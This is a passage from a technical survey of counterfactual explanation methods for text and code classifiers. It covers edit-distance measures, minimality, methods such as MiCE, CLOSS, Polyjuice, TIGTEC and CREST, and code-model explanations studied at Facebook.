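| slow but dull (B) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| slow and dull (C) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| slow and boring | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| slow but soporific | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

"Slow and boring" is the smallest of the four edits when measured in characters, even though it changes two words, because "boring" shares four letters with "moving". "Slow but soporific" is the largest when measured in subwords, even though it changes only one word. A search that counts subwords will therefore tend to avoid rare words, as a search for low perplexity does. All four edits are the same size when measured in phrases.

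Words seem the best default unit for counting changes to text, because readers notice changed words and don't see subwords. Counting by phrase makes sense when one change forces another, as changing a word to "dull" arguably forces changing another to "and". Similarly, renaming one variable in a program alters every line that uses it, which could count as one change or several.

The distance and the text length it is divided by must be counted in the same unit. Benoit Cea (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, defines the distance over characters but divides it by the number of words, which would give edit C a score of 1.50 on a scale meant to end at 1. The thesis reports smaller edits than MiCE's on film reviews (0.133 against 0.173), but the comparison is valid only if both scores used the same units.

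### Small edits with large effects on meaning

Adding "not" to get "The film is slow but not moving" takes one insertion, scores 0.17, and reverses the verdict. Wang and colleagues list inserting "not" among the standard ways to generate counterfactuals. "Although slow, the movie moves you" means nearly the same as the original but scores 1.00, as does the complete rewrite, D.

A one-word edit that reverses a text's meaning still scores as a small change. This is appropriate when the aim is sparsity, because the edit leaves only one candidate cause, which is what an explanation needs. But the score is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of how similar the two texts are.

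Two other measures consider more than the wording. The parse-tree edit distance compares grammatical structure. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and the distance is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. If the trees leave out the words and the parser treats "moving" as an adjective, B and C both score zero. The measure detects changes in sentence structure but misses the word swaps that flip many sentiment labels.

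Embedding similarity compares meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v that an encoder gives the two texts:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result depends on the encoder, which may place "moving" and "not moving" close together because they concern the same subject. Some versions also ignore word order. Benoit Cea averages the token vectors, so "The film is moving but slow" gets the same vector as the original, although many readers would take it as a complaint.

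Minimising a distance based on embedding similarity also has the drawback of favouring edits that preserve the meaning, so it will probably rank "slow but touching" above "slow but dull". That suits someone looking for the classifier's mistakes, but it steers the search towards adversarial examples.

### Measures adapted to a domain

Benoit Cea mainly criticizes Levenshtein distance for treating every domain alike. In a radiology report, deleting "no" from "no nodules" counts as much as deleting "small" from "small nodules". The thesis reimplements MiCE and tries two other criteria for choosing among valid edits, the averaged-vector cosine and MAUVE. MAUVE turns two collections of texts into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how each collection is spread over the clusters. An edit scores well if the edited texts, as a collection, stay similar to the originals.

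The test covered English film reviews, Chilean tweets and Spanish radiology reports, and judged each criterion by the perplexity of the edits it selected. MAUVE and Levenshtein came out level on the film reviews, and MAUVE had the worst average on the radiology reports, where a domain-specific measure should have helped most. On the tweets, the result depended on the language of the label given to the editing model:

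| Label language | Levenshtein | Cosine | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,778 | 2,065 | 2,464 |
| Spanish | 2,575 | 1,580 | 1,443 |

Benoit Cea reads the Spanish row as partial support for adapted measures. But the ranking reverses when only the label's language changes, which looks more like noise. The thesis ran each setting once. For one setting on film reviews, the average perplexity (lower is more fluent) rose from 71 to 319 when the sample grew from 100 texts to 1,000, so a few extreme texts may dominate these averages.

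The criticism of Levenshtein distance still seems right, but MAUVE is an odd replacement. It measures plausibility, or whether edited texts look typical of the domain, and doesn't limit how much an edit changes. A more direct remedy would be to keep counting changed words but weight some, such as negations and measurements, more heavily.

### Sparsity, closeness and minimality

Sparsity counts the changed units, while closeness measures the total distance, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Raising a loan applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 is sparse but not very close. Nudging twenty features by 1% each is close but not sparse. For tables, the usual measure of closeness adds up the changes after dividing each by its feature's typical spread:

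d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute difference between feature j's values and their median. Wachter and colleagues expected a distance that divides each feature's change by MADⱼ to produce sparse counterfactuals, but Keane and Smyth cite tests in which many of the counterfactuals changed more than four features.

The same thing happens with text. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) describes GYC, a generator that stays close to the input by rewarding a language model for giving the original text a high probability, not by counting changed words. From "I am very disappointed with the service" it produced "I am very pleased with the service", which changes one word of seven, and "I am very pleased to get a good service", which takes five word edits.

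Two sparse edits of similar size can explain different things. On 76 film reviews, the average edit size was 0.149 for people and 0.179 for MiCE, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The human edits were meant to change the true label and MiCE's were meant to change the classifier's prediction, so neither set should be treated as the correct answer when evaluating the other.

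Calling an edit minimal is a claim about other edits that are not shown. The local version of this claim is that none of the edit's changes is superfluous. A greedy search can check this by undoing one change at a time and keeping the reversal whenever the label stays flipped. For example, restoring "but" in edit C leaves the label negative, so the search keeps that reversal and arrives at edit B. With k changes, the search takes at most k(k + 1)/2 calls to the classifier, or 820 for a 40-word edit.

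When the search stops, reverting any single change would undo the flip, but reverting two together might not. For example, a classifier that handles double negatives correctly would call "The film is slow but never not dull" negative. Removing "never" leaves "not dull", removing "not" leaves "never dull", and changing "dull" back to "moving" gives "never not moving", all of which are positive. The greedy search therefore stops with three changes, although removing both "never" and "not" would give edit B.

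The MiCE paper acknowledges that its edits are not minimal "in a precise sense" and suggests a stricter test, under which an edit is minimal only if no smaller subset of its changes flips the prediction. For a 40-word edit, that means ruling out about 10¹² subsets.

Passing the stricter test would still not prove global minimality, because a smaller edit might change different words altogether. One-word edits are the easy case. Only the unchanged text is smaller, so A and B are both globally minimal by word count. For longer edits, the number of alternatives with k substitutions in a text of n tokens, with a vocabulary of V, is:

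C(n, k) × (V − 1)ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. Proving that a four-token edit to a 230-token review is minimal requires ruling out every three-token edit. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ such edits, even without counting insertions and deletions. Checking them at a million classifications a second would take over a million years.

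If a table is small enough, one can list every possible input and measure how far an explanation's edit exceeds the true minimum, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) does. For free text, one can usually claim only that the edit was the smallest valid one among the candidates tried.

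## Generating counterfactuals for text classifiers

Since nobody can check every possible edit to a text, a counterfactual explanation is only as good as the candidates a method tries. Most methods find candidates in four steps, which later approaches that prompt large language models largely reuse. For "The film is slow but moving", the steps are:

1. Find the words that influence the prediction most, here probably "moving". Confining the edit to these words favours sparsity.
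2. Propose replacements. A masked language model suggests words that fit the gap, such as "dull", which favours plausibility.
3. Run the explained model on each candidate and keep those that change its prediction, which enforces validity.
4. Look for a smaller edit that still works, which favours sparsity again.

Methods differ mainly in how firmly they enforce each constraint. Some constraints are hard limits, and the method rejects any candidate that breaks them. Others are penalties that only lower a candidate's score, so a large change can still be selected if it flips the label confidently enough. The rest are left to the generator, which tends to satisfy them, but no later step checks the result. Most methods enforce validity as a hard limit and leave plausibility to the generator.

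### MiCE

The method in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* uses all four steps. Its generator, called the editor, is T5, a language model that can fill a single gap with several words.

The first stage trains the editor on texts from the classifier's own task. MiCE measures each token's importance by the gradient of the classifier's score, meaning how fast the score would change if the token's vector moved slightly:

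importance(i) = Σⱼ |∂s / ∂eᵢⱼ|

Here s is the classifier's score for the label, and eᵢⱼ is component j of the vector for token i. MiCE hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the most important, and writes the label in front of the text. T5 then learns to restore the missing words. For example, it learns to fill the blank in "positive: The film is slow but ___" with "moving".

In the second stage, MiCE puts the opposite label in front of the text. Given "negative: The film is slow but ___", the editor should propose something like "dull". MiCE uses a binary search to choose how many tokens to hide, between 0% and 55%. It hides fewer if a proposal flips the label and more if none does. Each round tests four levels, with 15 proposals sampled at each. A beam search keeps the three candidates with the highest probability of the new label according to the classifier, and the next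 round starts from those. MiCE stops after the first round that produces a flip, or after three rounds.

MiCE masks at most 55% of the text in each round. This limit helps keep the edits plausible, because its editor, T5, sometimes produced degenerate text when more was masked. Apart from this limit, plausibility comes from the editor rather than the search, since MiCE measures fluency only after the search has finished.

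The results were as follows, where the fluency ratio is the loss ratio R from earlier, with a target of 1:

| Task | Flip rate | Share of words changed | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions (RACE) | 0.915 | 0.331 | 0.981 |

In these runs, the editor learned from the classifier's predicted labels. Training it on the correct labels gave similar results, so someone without labelled data can still use the method.

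The MiCE paper also tested what each component contributes by removing it. On IMDB:

| Version | Flip rate | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.000 | 0.173 |
| Editor trained with random words hidden | 1.000 | 0.257 |
| Labels shown only while training the editor | 0.999 | 0.327 |
| No training of the editor | 0.995 | 0.360 |
| Labels shown only while editing | 0.997 | 0.362 |
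| No labels at either stage | 0.994 | 0.369 |

The flip rate hardly changes because the search keeps hiding more text until an edit flips the prediction. A worse editor therefore produces larger edits instead of more failures, so a flip rate near 100% is weak evidence that a generator is good. The search had less room to compensate on the harder reading questions, where hiding text at random cut the flip rate from 0.915 to 0.799.

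The search also requires a lot of computation. Each round after the first generates and classifies 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidates, and processing one film review takes about 15 seconds.

Requiring edits to be plausible and sparse can help expose the shortcuts a classifier uses. In one example, MiCE flipped the label of an enthusiastic review from positive to negative by changing the closing score from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving the praise in place. To see whether this was a pattern, the MiCE paper examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words, and compared how often each token was removed or inserted with how common it was in the reviews. High scores such as 10/10 and 8/10 were among the tokens most over-represented in removals when the target label was negative, as was 4/10 when the target was positive. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score rather than the rest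 of the review. A nonsense string might also have flipped the label, but it would not have revealed this reliance on the score.

### Removing words and following gradients

SEDC, the word-removal method that Martens and Provost published in 2014, explains a classification by listing words whose removal changes the label, and it has no generator. For a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, removing words one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the current label, until the score crosses the boundary gives the shortest such list. For other classifiers, SEDC searches by extending the most promising set of removals.

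SEDC pursues sparsity directly and has no plausibility constraint. This matters little if the classifier only records which words occur, because a page without a given word is not an unusual input. But when SEDC deletes words, a classifier that uses word order can receive a fragment such as "The film is slow but". Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that SEDC's explanations differ from what "counterfactual" now usually means, a complete text of the other class.

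HotFlip, which began as an attack, substitutes tokens. If gᵢ is the gradient of the target label's score at position i, then replacing the current token, with vector eᵢ, by a token s, with vector eₛ, changes the score by roughly:

(eₛ − eᵢ) · gᵢ

One gradient calculation therefore ranks all of the roughly 180,000 one-token replacements in a six-token sentence. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one, so HotFlip still has to test its best candidates. The formula also does not favour English words over strings such as "qx". *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes methods that choose the most influential substitution from those that choose among plausible ones.

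Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their method, CLOSS, first adjusts the vectors of the input tokens by minimising:

(classification loss for the new label) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

The second term is a penalty that tends to keep most vectors unchanged. The adjusted vectors usually don't correspond to actual words, so CLOSS passes them through the classifier's encoder and a language-model layer to get real tokens for each position. Sampling 30 points along the adjustment gives 30 candidates per position.

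Next, CLOSS estimates how useful each substitution is in combination with others. It applies random sets of substitutions and calculates an approximate Shapley value, a measure from game theory of a player's contribution to a team:

value(s) = (average effect of sets that contain s) − (average effect of sets that do not)

This can find substitutions that work only together, which ranking single words would miss. With the default settings, it takes 2 × 5 × 30 = 300 calls to the classifier, regardless of the text's length. A beam search then builds the edit, scoring each candidate by the new label's probability minus the share of tokens changed. It stops as soon as the label flips and never changes more than 15% of the tokens. The search thus enforces sparsity through both a penalty and a hard limit, but it doesn't score plausibility, which is a by-product of the language model.

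Pope and Fern tested the method on 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words. For a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, they found:

| Method | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, with a tuned search | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72 |
| CLOSS without adjusting the vectors | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 85 |

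Leaving out the vector adjustment made the text more fluent but caused more failures. The adjustment pushes candidates towards the new label, but it can also push them outside the region covered by the language model's training text. Using Shapley values improved all three figures. Human judges ranked CLOSS's edits well above HotFlip's for grammar.

CLOSS can only substitute tokens, so when it needed to remove a sentiment phrase, it sometimes replaced the phrase with non-words. Edit A ("slow but qx") has the same problem, but CLOSS produced it despite having a built-in language model. Its average perplexity was still good, so that measure can't replace checking each explanation.

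Pope and Fern also adapted several attacks to the task. One, BAE, takes its replacements from BERT and normally requires the edited text to stay close in meaning to the original. BAE failed on 69.4% of the reviews with this requirement and on 16.6% without it. The requirement makes sense for an attack, which must leave the correct label unchanged, but it blocks most of the edits an explanation could use.

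### Generators that rewrite the sentence

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, separated the generator from the classifier. They trained GPT-2 on pairs of original and edited sentences so that it writes variations on any sentence. The user can choose the type of variation with a control code and put blanks in the sentence to show where the change should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle.

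Polyjuice doesn't use the explained model when generating text. As Madsen and colleagues note, its outputs become explanations only when someone selects those that change the prediction most. Their sparsity and plausibility are by-products of the sentence pairs GPT-2 learned from. Unlike the other methods, Polyjuice has control codes that tell the user what kind of change caused a flip. If a negation flips a sentiment label, the classifier is probably working as it should, but a flip caused by shuffling phrases is worth investigating. The outputs still need checking, because some contained placeholder words such as "EMPTY" when *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) applied Polyjuice to sentences that mention sensitive attributes.

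GYC, the generator of Madaan and colleagues, also uses GPT-2 but steers it during generation, without retraining it. It shifts the model's internal state, the stored vectors from which GPT-2 predicts the next word, so as to maximise:

λ₁ · (log-probability of the original text) + λ₂ · (score for the new label) + λ₃ · (variety of the outputs)

GYC first sets only λ₁ above zero and searches for a shift that makes GPT-2 reproduce the input. It then lowers λ₁ and raises the other two weights, so the text moves away from the original and towards the new label. If the gradients of the model that scores the label are unavailable, GYC samples texts and reinforces those that score well.

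GYC sets no hard limits, and even validity depends on its weighting. On restaurant and business reviews of at most 15 words, 70% of GYC's outputs had a new label, compared with 11% when BERT replaced one random word. GYC's outputs kept less of the original content, with a similarity score of 0.61 compared with 0.83 for BERT's. Madaan and colleagues counted the new labels with a separately trained classifier, so the 70% does not measure how often GYC changed the prediction of a particular model being explained. They also found that the first step, reproducing the input, required too much computation for longer texts.

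### Searches with an explicit cost

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, returned to replacing one token at a time. TIGTEC ranks tokens by the attention the classifier pays to them, or by SHAP, an importance score that needs no access to the classifier's internals. It hides one of the top tokens, takes the 50 most likely replacements from a masked language model, and continues from the candidate with the lowest cost:

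cost(x′) = −[ p(y′ | x′) − α · (1 − cos(x, x′)) / 2 ]

The first term is the classifier's probability for the new label y′, and the second penalizes changes in meaning from the original, as measured by sentence vectors. The cutoff at 50 replacements is a hard but crude limit on plausibility, because the 50th most likely word may be sensible in one gap and absurd in another. TIGTEC also rejects flips that barely succeed. With two classes and the default margin of 0.15, the new label must have a probability of at least 0.65.

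The penalty is weak at α = 0.3, the value Bhan and colleagues suggest. In their tests, Polyjuice's rewrites changed over 70% of the words and had an average cosine of about 0.55 with the originals. The penalty for such a rewrite is 0.3 × 0.45 / 2, or about 0.07, so a rise of seven percentage points in the label's probability would offset it. TIGTEC's own edits changed only 4.2% of the words on short film reviews, with a success rate of 98.2%, but this is probably due more to changing one important token at a time than to the penalty. When Bhan and colleagues chose the tokens at random, the share of words changed rose from 4.2% to 9.4%, while the success rate fell only from 96.2% to 92.0%. As with MiCE, choosing where to edit mainly reduced the number of words changed.

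Gilo and Markovitch treat the task as a general search problem in which the user supplies the distance. Their program, TCE-SEARCH, can replace, insert or delete a word at each step. It can also swap in a word that is unusually common in training texts of the target class, provided it is the same part of speech. The program always continues from the text t with the lowest value of:

(1 − w) · d(x, t) + w · h(t)

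Here d is the chosen distance from the original, and h measures how far the classifier is from the required confidence in the new label. The search begins with w = 1, so only the classifier's confidence counts and the label flips quickly. It then repeats, halving w each time to give distance more weight. The user can stop it at any point and take the best result so far.

TCE-SEARCH is the only one of these methods with a hard limit on fluency. It discards any text whose loss under a language model fine-tuned on the same kind of text exceeds 1.5 times the original's. With the loss ratios assumed earlier for the running example, it would reject "slow but qx" (1.84) and accept "slow but dull" (1.22). Because the loss is averaged over the whole text, the limit is weaker for long texts. Gilo and Markovitch asked people to rate how much 50 edited texts resembled film reviews, on a scale of 1 to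 5. The edited texts averaged 3.33 and the originals 3.66. The difference was not statistically significant, but 50 texts are too few to show that there is no difference.

Searching one word at a time has trouble with long inputs. On texts of up to 256 words, TCE-SEARCH and MiCE changed these shares of the words:

| Dataset | TCE-SEARCH | MiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.560 | 0.266 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.448 | 0.320 |
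| Tweets about airlines | 0.257 | 0.269 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.207 | 0.256 |

TCE-SEARCH did worse on Yelp and Amazon even though it was minimising exactly this distance, probably because of its starting point. To guarantee an answer, it begins with the nearest training text that has the other label, and returns that text if it finds nothing closer within its budget. That text is entirely plausible because it is real, but it is no better as an explanation than edit D, the complete rewrite. When Gilo and Markovitch had TCE-SEARCH minimise the distance between sentence vectors or parse trees instead, it beat MiCE on all four datasets. Its main advantages are that users can change the distance without retraining anything and that it works on any classifier, including those without gradients.

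### The cost of searching for the smallest edit

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) argue in *CREST* that searching for the smallest edit can do harm, so their method omits that search. CREST uses a rationalizer to choose which words to hide. A rationalizer is a classifier that learns to select a few words of the input and predict the label from those alone. The user caps the selection at a share of the tokens, such as 30%. CREST then puts the opposite label in front of the text, as in MiCE, and T5 fills the gaps. CREST presents the result without testing it or shrinking the edit.

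Treviso and colleagues compared CREST with MiCE on film reviews, running MiCE both with its binary search and with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. They also included edits by people:

| Method | Has the intended label | Perplexity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 72.9 | 0.14 |
| MiCE with binary search | 72.1% | 76.7 | 0.20 |
| MiCE, 30% hidden | 76.8% | 79.4 | 0.39 |
| MiCE, 50% hidden | 83.2% | 89.9 | 0.65 |
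| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.8% | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.2% | 50.7 | 0.66 |

CREST's budget limits how many tokens it masks but not how many it generates to replace them, so masking 50% of the tokens can lead to an edit distance of 0.66.

They conclude that directly optimising for closeness can make counterfactuals less valid, less fluent and less diverse. The table supports this for validity but is mixed on fluency, because CREST's perplexity improved with larger edits while MiCE's got worse. On pairs of sentences from SNLI, MiCE without the search and with 30% hidden did better on both validity and fluency. The diversity result may follow almost automatically from how diversity was measured. People's edits to the film reviews scored as the least diverse of all, so the measure seems mainly to penalise text kept from the original.

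The conclusion also depends on how validity was measured. A separate classifier, to which MiCE had no access, judged whether each edit had the intended label. MiCE stops soon after its own classifier's prediction changes, so many of its edits lie just across that classifier's boundary, where a second classifier can easily disagree. Such disagreement is a defect if the edits are used as training data, but not if they are used to explain MiCE's classifier. For example, changing 7/10 to 4/10 under an enthusiastic review would fail the test with any judge that takes the whole review into account, yet it was the most informative edit in the MiCE experiments.

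The human edits were the smallest in the table, yet almost all had the intended label, so a small change need not be ambiguous. CREST's edits had lower perplexity (50.7) than the original reviews (66.5), but this should be interpreted with care because four annotators who rated a sample of edits found the human ones more natural.

### Editing the representation instead of the text

All these methods assume that a text can be edited to make the change of interest and still be plausible. This can be difficult when testing whether a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies relies on gender. If a biography mentions a women's college, swapping only the pronouns makes the text odd, but changing the college as well alters more than gender.

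Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, avoid the problem by editing the vector that an encoder such as BERT produces for the text. They split the vector x into two parts. One part, x∥, contains everything a linear model could use to predict the attribute. For an attribute with two values, this is a single direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The other part, x⊥, is the rest. To give the attribute the value z, they keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with a prediction from it:

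new x∥ = W(z) · x⊥ + b(z)

Regression on real texts that have the value z gives W(z) and b(z). Here, sparsity means that only a tiny part of the vector changes, and plausibility means that the new vector lies close to the vectors of real texts with the value z.

They tested the method on sentences generated from templates, for which true counterfactual sentences also exist, using classifiers trained to predict the mood each sentence describes. When gender was unrelated to mood in the training data, the edited vector and the true counterfactual sentence led to the same prediction 82.7% of the time. When the training data linked the two, agreement fell to 71.8%. This drop matters because classifiers that have learned such a link are the ones people would most want to explain. On restaurant reviews, the method got the direction of the effects right but overestimated their size. Changing the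 food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.83 stars when people rewrote the text and by 2.15 when the method edited the vector. For service, the figures were 1.36 and 2.02.

An edited vector can show that an attribute matters and roughly how much, but not which words carry it. This method works only for attributes that someone labeled beforehand.

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, turn edited vectors back into text. They train an inverter, a language model that generates a candidate text for a vector, encodes that text, and revises it based on how the two vectors differ. When they changed the gender in the vectors of short biographies, people usually read the resulting texts as being about someone of the intended gender. With one of the editing methods, annotators judged 86% of the formerly male biographies to be about women, compared with 10% before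 the edit.

The process can reveal associations that nobody would have thought to edit by hand. In doctors' biographies, "Dr." often became "Ms." when the gender changed from male to female. But the edits are hardly sparse. One biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who appeared on a professional list for 2017–2018. The counterfactual describes "Ms. Wax", changes the date to 2016 and gives a new list of practice areas that includes family law. The addition of family law might reflect an association with women in the encoder, while the date change is probably an inverter error.

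Avitan and colleagues measured the inverter's own effect by running it on unedited vectors. Average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 104.7 to 52.6, so inversion alone makes a text much more predictable. A classifier trained on the reconstructed biographies identified occupations with 81.5% accuracy, down from 86.4% with the originals, so some relevant detail had been lost. An edited biography should therefore be compared with the reconstruction from its unedited vector, not with the original. They acknowledge that even then it is hard to separate the inverter's mistakes from the effects of the edit.

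## Generating counterfactuals for code models

Code models make predictions about programs, such as whether a function has a security flaw or whether a change will slow down a website. The methods for generating counterfactual texts carry over to programs, but small errors matter more in code than in a review, because one wrong character may prevent a program from running.

Take this function in the language C:

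```
int get(int *list, int size, int i) {
    if (i >= size) return 0;
    return list[i];
}
```

The function returns item i of a list, counting from zero, or 0 if i is too large. It doesn't check for a negative i, so a call with i = −1 reads memory outside the list. Suppose a vulnerability detector, a classifier that labels functions vulnerable or safe, labels this one vulnerable but changes its label to safe once the condition reads `i < 0 || i >= size`, where `||` means "or". That edit inserts four tokens and shows that the original label depended on the missing check.

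A generator can also fail in ways that have no close parallel in text. It may drop a bracket, so that the code no longer parses, or call a method that does not exist. It may rename `size` to `length` in the condition but not in the first line, which leaves `length` undefined.

### Five checks on an edited program

Software can catch many of these errors. The checks below run from weak to strong, judged by how much of the program has to work:

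| Check | Edit it rejects | Edit it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable tokens, scored by a language model | `i >= qx` | `i >= length`, which is common in code, although nothing here is called `length` |
| Syntax, checked by a parser | `if (i >= size return 0;` | `i >= length` |
| Names and types | `i >= length`, and `list(i)`, which treats the list as a function | a fourth parameter that callers elsewhere do not supply |
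| Compilation of the whole project | the fourth parameter | `i > size`, which allows reading one item past the end |
| Tests | `i > size`, if a test asks for that item | the original flaw, if no test tries a negative number |

Weaker checks are still needed when a program passes stronger ones. A program whose variables all have random names can compile and pass every test, yet look unlike anything a programmer would write. The language model's score is the only check in the table that measures how closely a program resembles real code.

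A plausible counterfactual doesn't always have to pass every check, because the right standard depends on what code the explained model receives in use. For example, a counterfactual that explains why a detector labeled a function safe has to contain a flaw, and it may well fail a test. A tool that runs while a programmer is typing will even receive code that does not parse.

The last two checks need the rest of the project. Big-Vul and PrimeVul, two common datasets of vulnerable code, consist of single functions, so testing an edited function requires first retrieving and building the project it came from.

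### How natural is code?

Researchers call code natural if it resembles the code people write. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that such code is repetitive enough for a language model to predict. They measured predictability by cross-entropy, the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, using simple models that predict each token from the few before it. As the models used more preceding tokens, the cross-entropy of English fell from about 10 bits to under 8. For some of the ten Java projects they studied, it fell below 2 bits, a perplexity of less than four, as if the model were choosing between fewer than four equally likely tokens.

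Grammar accounts for much of this regularity. Pârtachi and Sugiyama (2025), in *Bringing Structure to Naturalness*, cite earlier work in which removing the syntax tokens made code less predictable. In `if (i >= size) return 0;`, six of the nine tokens are keywords, operators or punctuation. Averaging over all nine dilutes the effect of an odd name, just as a long review dilutes the effect of "qx". Scoring names, method calls and values separately should work better. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) similarly recommends averaging over meaningful units of code. It also warns that code a model predicts poorly is not necessarily hard for people to understand.

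The naturalness of code depends on the code it is compared with. For each of the ten Java projects, a model trained on the same project predicted its code better than models trained on the other nine. A generator trained on public code may therefore assign low probability to a company's method names, even though the company's models process them routinely. Scores also vary by programming language. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), shell scripts had the highest perplexity of any language under all 18 models tested, so a cutoff chosen for one language shouldn't be reused for another.

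In *CodeBERT-NT*, Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) measured naturalness with CodeBERT, a masked language model for code. They masked parts of each line one at a time and recorded, among other things, CodeBERT's confidence in its top prediction. On buggy versions of 40 Java projects, ranking lines by these scores found the buggy ones better than ranking them at random or by complexity, and slightly better than using simpler language models trained on the project itself.

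If buggy code tends to be less natural, a generator that favours natural code will also favour correct code. This helps when the counterfactual has to repair a flaw but makes it harder to introduce one.

### Three conditions for a counterfactual program

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) adapted the text methods to models that Facebook used to review diffs. A diff shows the lines a programmer adds and deletes in a submitted change, with some unchanged lines around them. One model predicted whether a diff would slow the software down (a performance regression), another whether the programmer's test plan needed a screenshot, and a third whether the diff might let untrusted data spread (taint propagation).

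Write M for the explained model, G for the correct answer, P for the original program and π(P) for the changed one. They require that:

- the prediction changes: M(P) ≠ M(π(P))
- the correct answer changes: G(P) ≠ G(π(P))
- the changed program is natural, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as P

The stricter convention from natural language processing requires the correct answer to change, which excludes adversarial examples. Cito and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can enforce this requirement, because nobody has the correct answer for a newly generated program. Even for a real diff, nobody knows for certain whether it will slow the software down until the software runs.

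They answer that an accurate model's predictions are nearly always correct on natural programs, so a change in the prediction nearly always means a change in the correct answer. They underestimate the effect of searching for edits that change the prediction. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 natural edits, of which 10 change the correct answer, and the model predicts correctly on 99% of the edits of each kind. About 10 edits then flip the prediction because the answer changed, and about 10 of the other 990 flip it by mistake, so about half of the resulting explanations violate the condition.

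Explanations that violate the condition can still expose a model's mistakes, and Cito and colleagues use them this way. If the only way to remove a performance warning is to change a call that displays part of the user interface, which has nothing to do with speed, they conclude that the warning was a false alarm. The edit gives good reason to doubt the warning but doesn't prove it false, because it shows only that one of the two predictions is wrong, and that could be the one for the edited program.

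### Growing sets of masked tokens

Their search starts with single tokens and adds more only when it has to:

1. Mask each token of the diff in turn and let a masked language model propose replacements.
2. Run the explained model on each result, and keep the replacements that flip its prediction.
3. Take the most promising set of tokens that has not produced a flip, and form larger sets by adding one more token to it.
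4. Mask all the tokens of each new set together, ask for new replacements, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The search never enlarges a set that already works, which favours sparsity. But it can miss a working pair if neither token looked promising alone, so it doesn't guarantee minimality.

Cito and colleagues illustrate the results with a diff that replaces the call `genStoreHandle`, which is optimised for the task, with the generic `genHandle`. The diff also adds code to save content and display a dialog. Suppose the model predicts a performance regression, but no longer does so when `genHandle` is replaced with `genSimple`. The programmer can then focus on that call and set aside the rest of the diff.

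In the bad edit, the function's last line returns `await 5`. The keyword `await` makes a program wait for a task to finish, and 5 is not a task. A parser would accept the line because it is grammatical, but a type checker should reject it. The model might stop producing its warning just because its training data contained no such code, and the programmer would then look for the problem in the return statement.

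Even the good edit has the same ambiguity as edit B ("slow but dull"). `genHandle` may have triggered the warning, or the model may associate `genSimple` with fast code. Because the input is a diff, the programmer can easily check by putting the deleted `genStoreHandle` back. If that also removes the warning, `genHandle` is more likely to be the cause.

### One decision, many changed tokens

Before designing the method, Cito and colleagues discussed about ten predictions with each of three engineers. The engineers found changes at opposite ends of a diff confusing, so the method prefers changes that are close together. They also saw little use in edits that changed a name in only one place, so the method replaces every occurrence of a name.

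Consistent replacement conflicts with sparsity. If a class name occurs twelve times in a diff, replacing it is one decision but changes twelve tokens. A limit of five tokens would exclude this edit, and ranking by the number of changed tokens would place it below an edit that makes three unrelated changes. When Cito and colleagues later tested the method, a participant disliked one explanation because it changed too many tokens. The researchers say consistent replacement can cause this problem.

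Readers see the replacement of the name as a single change, but it changes the model's input at twelve positions, and perhaps only one of them matters. The usual way to find out is to undo the changes one at a time, but each partly undone version mixes two names and is no longer plausible, so it seems best to report both counts, as in "one name, twelve occurrences".

The effect of a renaming edit also depends on the kind of name. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` makes the program run different code, which could change the correct answer, while renaming a local variable everywhere does not change the program's behaviour. One of the illustrations traces a taint warning to the variable name `content`. If renaming that variable alone removed the warning, the edit would violate the condition on the correct answer, but it would show that the model relies on names instead of following the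 data.

### The evidence from Facebook

Cito and colleagues showed three engineers and research scientists at Facebook 30 randomly chosen predictions with up to five explanations each. The participants rated the explanations useful or very useful in 25 cases (83.3%), including 9 rated very useful. They also judged whether each prediction was a true or false alarm, and were right in 26 cases (86.6%).

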